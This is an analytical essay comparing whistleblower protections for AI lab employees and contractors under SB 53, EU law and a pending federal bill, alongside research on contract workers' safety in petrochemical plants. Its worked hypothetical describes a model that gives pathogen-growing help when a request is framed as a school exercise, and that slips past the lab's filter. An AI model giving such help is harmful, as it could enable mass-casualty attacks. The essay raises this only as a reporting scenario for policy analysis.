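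The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count, however much damage it does. By comparison, New York's general whistleblower law protects contractors as well as employees and applies to significant harm to a single person.

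SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, and a covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. To claim protection from retaliation, the employee needs "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone who reports an honest hunch may therefore have used the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if their name gets out and the company retaliates.

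If employees who qualify show in court that their report contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps employees because motives are otherwise hard to prove. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is little for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, so a lawsuit by the employee is the more serious threat.

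SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it places extra duties on those with over $500 million in revenue. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) noted that some models at the time fell below the computing threshold. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed it. Anthropic had already published a compliance framework for SB 53, so it evidently expected to be covered.

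SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly, according to Transformer. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full time for one lab on a long contract could argue in court that they are an employee.

### European law and the bills in Congress

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people. Article 4 protects a range of people, including former employees, job applicants, contractors, subcontractors, suppliers and people who help someone report, and OpenAI's policy lists them in an EU appendix. Whether they can report depends mainly on the subject, because the Directive covers breaches of EU law rather than dangers in general. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Directive to breaches of that Act.

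The Directive also protects people who go to the press or to campaign groups if the company or the authorities failed to act in time, if the public is in imminent danger, or if a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or destroyed evidence. Neither SB 53 nor the main bill in Congress gives comparable protection for going to the press.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley with support from both parties, would protect people who report a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill would also protect people who report security flaws that could let outsiders steal a model, and it would stop employers from using contracts to waive these rights. It would cover only reports made to the government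 or to someone inside the company.

Accounts differ on whether the original bill covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues write that a version proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026 extends protection to contractors, which implies that the original did not. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists independent contractors among those the original covers. Either way, it isn't clear that a rater on a supplier's payroll would qualify, because an independent contractor is usually self-employed.

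In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress replaced California's SB 53 without passing its own whistleblower protections, lab employees could have less protection than they do now.

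### How the rules compare

The table includes the labs' survey answers where their policies are not public. A dash means the lab has given no clear public answer.

| Rule | Contractors and supplier staff | Outside evaluators | What counts as a concern | Who handles it | Reports outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Extended workers | Not named | Breaches of law or policy | Company investigators, or the team responsible | Government agencies |
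| OpenAI, 2026 | Yes, but sometimes through their own employer first | Probably | Misconduct and any good-faith safety concern | Company investigators for misconduct; compliance for safety | Government bodies, including Congress |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Unclear | Apparently | Breaches of its scaling policy | Responsible Scaling Officer or president | Yes, according to its survey answer |
| Google | Yes | Apparently | Breaches of law and wider safety concerns | Its whistleblowing function | Yes, according to its survey answer |
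| Meta | — | — | Breaches of its code, at least | — | — |
| xAI | — | — | Breaches of law | Apparently compliance or legal staff | Regulators |
| California, including SB 53 | No | No | Breaches of law; for covered employees, also catastrophic risk | The employer, the attorney general or a federal authority | Government |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Yes | Yes, if they are contractors or suppliers | Breaches of EU law | The company or a public authority | Authorities; the public in limited cases |
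| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Independent contractors, though accounts differ | Unclear | Substantial dangers, security flaws and breaches of law | The company or government officials | Government |

### One hazard seen by four people

Suppose a large California lab with the same policy as OpenAI is about to release a model. The model gives accurate help with growing a dangerous pathogen if a user presents the request as a school exercise, and the lab's filter doesn't detect this. The lab has broken no law so far. Four people discover the problem and want to report it.

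**A safety researcher at the lab** who tests models for biological risks is almost certainly a covered employee under SB 53, so she may warn her manager, the attorney general or a federal authority. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the flaw creates a specific and substantial danger and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. Her test results should help her show this.

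**A product engineer at the lab** finds the same answers in the logs of a new feature. The company's policy covers him, but SB 53 may not, because his job is to make the feature work. He would be safer if he could point to a breach of law, which any employee may report. It would be a breach if managers decided to ignore a promise in the lab's published framework to fix such flaws before release, or if the lab told the public that its filter works when it knows otherwise. He therefore has a reason to read the framework before he complains.

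**A rater in California** works for a labelling supplier and sees several of the answers in one week. SB 53 doesn't make her a covered employee of the lab. California's general law protects her from her own employer if she reports a breach of law to the government or to her managers, but she is unlikely to know whether the lab has broken its framework. If she writes directly to the lab's engineers, who can fix the model, the general law may not protect her, because they are neither public officials nor her managers. A court might decide otherwise if the lab were her joint employer. If it isn't, she must rely mainly on the lab's policy, which her employer never adopted.

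**A labeller in Kenya** who works for another supplier is in the same position. Neither SB 53 nor California's general law protects her, because her contract doesn't come under the state's employment law. Kenyan law would determine whether her employer could dismiss her. On paper, the lab's policy covers her as a member of its extended workforce. If her supplier retaliated, the lab could end the supplier's contract, but she might then lose her job anyway. Her best hope may be a supplier willing to object on her behalf, as Sama did over OpenAI's request for illegal images.

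Grassley's bill would help the engineer most, because it would protect him even if he did not work on safety and could not show that anyone had broken the law. The rater and the labeller would gain less unless the final text clearly covered suppliers' staff.

### Trade secrets and the case for narrow coverage

Labs have a legitimate interest in limiting who may disclose what. Bullock and Arnold, who support whistleblower protection, accept that a very broad law could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor. Transformer reports that executives fear staff would release trade secrets in the name of whistleblowing. These worries grow as more people are covered, and a contractor may move to a rival's project within weeks. LawAI acknowledges that a narrow rule also directs reports to people who know enough to judge a risk.

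Whether a report exposes a lab's secrets depends on who receives it. A contract rater can describe a flaw to the attorney general without revealing anything to competitors, while a senior researcher who posts a training method online reveals it to them despite being an employee. *SB 53* exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so a competitor can't get a copy by asking the state for one. Lawmakers could extend that exemption to contractors' reports. Protecting people from retaliation also doesn't give them access to more secrets, because they can report only what they have already seen.

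Mass reporting is a practical problem. If one in 200 of the 50,000 data workers on Anthropic's platforms filed a report each year, there would be 250 reports to read. At four hours each, that would take 1,000 hours, or about half of one person's working year. A lab could easily spare that time, but a state office with no AI specialists would find it harder, and many of the reports would probably be about pay or confusing instructions. The office could ask reporters for the prompt, the answer and the date, which would help it quickly tell whether several people had seen the same fault.

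A worker may also notice a risk without knowing enough to judge it. The rater can't say whether the pathogen instructions would work, but she may be the first to see that the model gives them to anyone who mentions a school. A safety researcher can then test the instructions.

Wider coverage would not guarantee that anyone acts on a report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if no one has broken the law, and that the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change course. Contractors face a further problem, because a lab can ask a supplier to take a contractor off a project without giving a reason, and the supplier may then have no other work for them. A law against dismissal by the supplier would do little for that contractor unless it also stopped the lab from having them removed.

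## Contract workers in petrochemical plants: measured effects on safety

No published study appears to measure how contract staffing affects safety at AI labs. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that only about 1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system. Better evidence comes from American petrochemical plants, where employees and contract workers often do similar jobs at the same site.

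On 23 October 1989 an explosion and fire at the Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people, four of them contract workers, and injured 232. A contracting firm involved in the accident had already had a death at the site that year, according to SAFTENG's *The infamous “Process Safety Contractor Safety Study” by the John Gray Institute*. Union representatives told Congress that plants increasingly relied on contract workers who lacked training and experience. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, then paid the John Gray Institute, part of Lamar University in Texas, to study contract labour across the industry.

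### What the John Gray Institute measured

The institute's final report, by Wells, Kochan and Smith, appeared in 1991 and drew on a national survey of plant managers, case studies of nine plants, a survey of 300 contracting firms, and interviews with about 600 employees and 600 contract workers. Oil & Gas Journal's *Improved Contractor Safety Training Urged* (1991) reported that contract workers worked 32% of the hours during normal operation and 54% during turnarounds, when a plant shuts down for major maintenance.

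According to *Contractor Safety Prequalification* (Philips and Waitzman, 2013), the pollster Louis Harris asked 120 plants for lists of the people who had worked there in April and May 1990. About a third supplied lists of employees and about a quarter supplied lists of contract workers. More than 90% of the people Harris then contacted took part in interviews, which gave a sample of 610 employees and 623 contract workers. Plants with poor safety records may have been less willing to hand over names, so the survey could understate injuries in both groups.

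| | Employees | Contract workers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training from the plant | Over 20 hours | About 3 hours |
| Safety training from the contractor | — | About 9 hours |
| Five years or less in the industry | 16% | 45% |
| Less than a year with their employer | 4% | 18% |
| Injury that needed first aid on the job, 1989 | 16% | 20% |
| Injury that needed a doctor, 1989 | 9% | 15% |
| Injury that led to lost time or light duty, 1989 | 7% | 10% |
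| Any of these injuries | 19% | 26% |

The economist James Rebitzer used the interviews to look for causes. He counted supervision as close if contract workers had to report accidents, injuries or safety problems to the plant's management, and only 28% had to. Close supervision was associated with about 20% fewer accidents among contract maintenance workers, after he controlled for demographics, union membership and training by the plant. Training by the plant was also associated with fewer accidents, while contract workers with little experience had more.

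Rebitzer noted that plants that supervise contract workers closely may also give them safer jobs, in which case the effect of the safer jobs would be wrongly attributed to supervision. Plants with a duty to report may also take safety seriously in other ways. The 20% is therefore better read as a difference between two kinds of plant than as the effect of adding one rule.

### Why plants kept their distance

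The institute's report attributed much of the problem to fear of "co-employment", the same joint-employer risk that gave Google a reason to keep its contractors out of meetings. A plant that wants to avoid co-employment leaves training and supervision to the contractor, which knows less about the plant's equipment and has less reason to pay for long training if its workers may soon leave.

*The Co-Employment Trap* (2025), a case from the hydrogen safety website H2tools, describes a facility where contract technicians came in every day and worked in the same group as employees. To avoid co-employment, the facility kept them out of production meetings, safety meetings, training and the short daily briefings known as toolbox meetings. One contract technician then made an error while testing an instrument, which caused a minor incident. Employees had learned the correct procedure at a toolbox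 meeting, and the company had wrongly assumed that the contractor would pass it on.

The institute's case studies found similar problems. Separating contract workers seemed to cause communication failures that bypassed safety procedures, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Contradictions Seen in OSHA's Safety Study* (1990), and seven of the nine plants either didn't track contractors' safety performance or paid it little attention. One plant had almost eliminated the distinction between employees and contract workers in its safety practices. It trained contract workers on arrival, often supervised them, and required contractors to pay wages comparable to its own. Its employees and main contract workers reported the lowest injury rates of the nine plants. However, nearly 90% of its contract workers had been there since the plant was built, so experience may explain much of the result.

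These findings are stronger evidence that distance is harmful than that liability causes it. Some evidence on the second point comes from South Korea, which in 2017 made firms legally accountable for the safety of contract workers on their sites. Ha (2021), in *Outsourcing Workplace Safety*, compared establishments that the change affected with others that it didn't, and found that the affected ones cut their contract workers by 18.1%. They did not hire employees to replace them, and total employment fell by 1.3%. Liability evidently influences how firms use contract workers, but the hosts responded by using fewer of them, not simply by looking after the same people better.

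### Objections to the study

Contract workers did more of the dangerous work, such as maintenance and renovation, which could explain their higher injury rate. Suppose that 28% of maintenance workers and 16% of other workers have an accident in a year, regardless of who employs them. If five-sixths of contract workers but only a quarter of employees do maintenance, then 26% of contract workers and 19% of employees will have an accident. This is the same gap as in the survey, even though being on a contract has no effect on accident risk in this example.

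Rebitzer dealt with this by comparing people within maintenance, where he found no statistically significant difference in accidents between contract workers and employees. This weakens the simple claim that contract workers are more accident-prone, but not his finding about supervision, which comes from maintenance workers alone. The comparison may also understate the risk to contract workers, because more of them had been in the job for only part of the year and so had less time to get hurt.

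Injury records were also incomplete. Contractors recorded their own workers' injuries, so official statistics counted them under other industries, such as construction. Frazier (1991), in *Managing Workplace Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry*, told Congress that OSHA chose which industries to inspect partly from these statistics, and that petrochemicals did not qualify as high-hazard. A quarter of the plant managers surveyed did not know how many contract workers had died at their plants, compared with 1.4% who did not know the number for employees. The institute therefore asked workers about their own injuries, although such answers depend on memory and leave out anyone who had died.

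The industry's best objection was that the study had not established any link between contractors and major process accidents, meaning fires, explosions and toxic releases. The Chemical Manufacturers Association made this complaint in Oil & Gas Journal's *Petrochem Health, Safety Training at Issue* (1991). The association was right, and the researchers had no good answer. They had acknowledged that existing records didn't adequately capture near misses, or fires and explosions that injured no one. The head of the main oil workers' union said that the industry had obstructed the research, and that the report should have called contract work inherently less safe.

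### The 1992 rule

The institute recommended that OSHA make plant managers responsible for the safety of everyone on site. The process-safety rule that OSHA issued in 1992 gave plants some of that responsibility. A plant that handles highly hazardous chemicals must:

- consider a contractor's safety record and programmes before choosing it;
- tell the contractor about known fire, explosion and toxic-release hazards related to its work;
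- explain what to do in an emergency;
- control when contract workers enter and leave process areas;
- check periodically that the contractor is meeting its own duties;
- keep a log of contract workers' injuries in those areas.

The contractor must train its workers, record that they understood the training, make sure they follow the plant's safety rules, and tell the plant about any hazards it finds or creates. Ecesis, which sells compliance software, describes the plant's duties and the contractor's duties as separate but interlocking.

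The rule deals well with the missing injury records and with careless selection of contractors. It is less effective against the failure in the H2tools case, because the plant can still give its information to the contractor and rely on the contractor to tell the workers. A separate federal rule on injury records (eCFR) also gives plants a reason not to supervise contract workers themselves. Whoever supervises a contract worker day to day must record that worker's injuries, so a plant that takes over supervision makes its own injury record look worse.

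Some people predicted that the rule and a similar one from the Environmental Protection Agency would together cut accidents by 80%. Philips and Waitzman write that nothing like this happened, and that researchers blamed poor implementation. No study appears to have isolated the effect of the contractor duties.

### Texas City and later accidents

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, none of whom worked directly for BP. They were in or near trailers close to a unit that BP's own operators were restarting. The US Chemical Safety Board found that no one had warned the people in the trailers about the restart.

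The contract workers who died at BP's Texas City refinery weren't running the unit, so the accident doesn't prove that contracting causes disasters, although people sometimes cite it as proof. It is better evidence about a plant's duties towards people it doesn't employ. For almost 13 years, a rule had required BP to tell contractors about hazards and control their presence near those hazards, yet contract workers were still next to a dangerous operation that they didn't know about. We can't tell from one accident how many others the rule prevented.

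The accident also drew attention to the gaps that Frazier had described 14 years earlier. Official figures showed no refinery deaths in 2002 or 2003, but the Houston Chronicle found at least nine, so the national statistics were still wrong despite the injury log.

Contract workers have continued to die in similar circumstances. At the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, in 2024, a contractor's maintenance crew opened a pipe that still held pressurised hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas, instead of a section nearby. Two workers died and 13 other people were injured, according to Chemical Processing's *Who's Responsible When a Contractor Gets Killed?*

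European records don't show how often contracting contributes to major accidents. In *Major accidents involving contractors*, Gyenes (2015) studied more than 800 accidents in a European Commission database and analysed 47 (about 6%) that involved contractors. In some of the 47, contract workers were only victims. It is also impossible to tell whether 6% is high or low without knowing what share of the work contractors did.

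### What carries over to AI labs

The breakdown in communication could most easily happen at AI labs too, since it only takes a worker missing a briefing and a company assuming someone else will pass on the message. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar misunderstanding in 2026 over whether a test was connected to the internet, although fear of co-employment doesn't seem to have caused it. A lab could also copy what Rebitzer counted as close supervision by requiring suppliers' workers to report faults in a model directly to the lab. There is no reason to expect the same 20% improvement, because the work and the dangers are so different.

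Contract workers in petrochemical plants did more of the dangerous jobs, but at AI labs, employees usually have the most dangerous access, including access to model weights. A simple count of thefts or serious errors could therefore make employees look less careful than contract raters who never had the chance to do much damage. A fair study would compare employees and contractors with the same access, as Rebitzer compared the two groups within maintenance.

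Harm is also harder to measure at AI labs than in petrochemical plants. A plant worker who breaks an arm knows when and where it happened, and has a strong personal reason to avoid it. A rater who approves a wrong answer about drug doses will probably never meet the person it hurts, and the harm may happen a year later, after thousands of other ratings and several rounds of training have also influenced the model. Labs can count injuries to data workers, such as the distress that Sama's labellers described, but those counts are little help in judging whether the model is safe.

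Harm to outsiders can sometimes be counted. The Upjohn Institute's review of research on contract work cites a study by Litwin, Avgar and Becker that linked outsourced hospital cleaning to infections among patients. Hospitals record infections, and there are enough of them to compare those that outsource cleaning with those that don't. The institute's survey of managers also represented a large number of plants, about 4,000. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so differences between them could have almost any cause.

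Comparisons within one lab are more promising. A lab could plant the same known faults in the work of employees and contract raters and count how many in each group report them. If 60% of employees and 50% of contract raters would report a fault, the lab would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. Large suppliers have enough raters for this, but few labs have that many employees doing the same job.

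A survey would be cheaper but less reliable. *Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture* (2026) describes a security survey sent to all 21,148 employees and outside staff of a global organisation. To save time, the survey measured several attitudes with only a few questions each, and answers about the same attitude often didn't agree well. People may also say they would report a fault and then not do it, whereas planting a fault shows whether they report it.

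Planted faults would not close the gap that the chemical manufacturers identified in 1991. They can show whether contract raters notice and report ordinary problems, but a catastrophe may start with a problem no one thought to plant.
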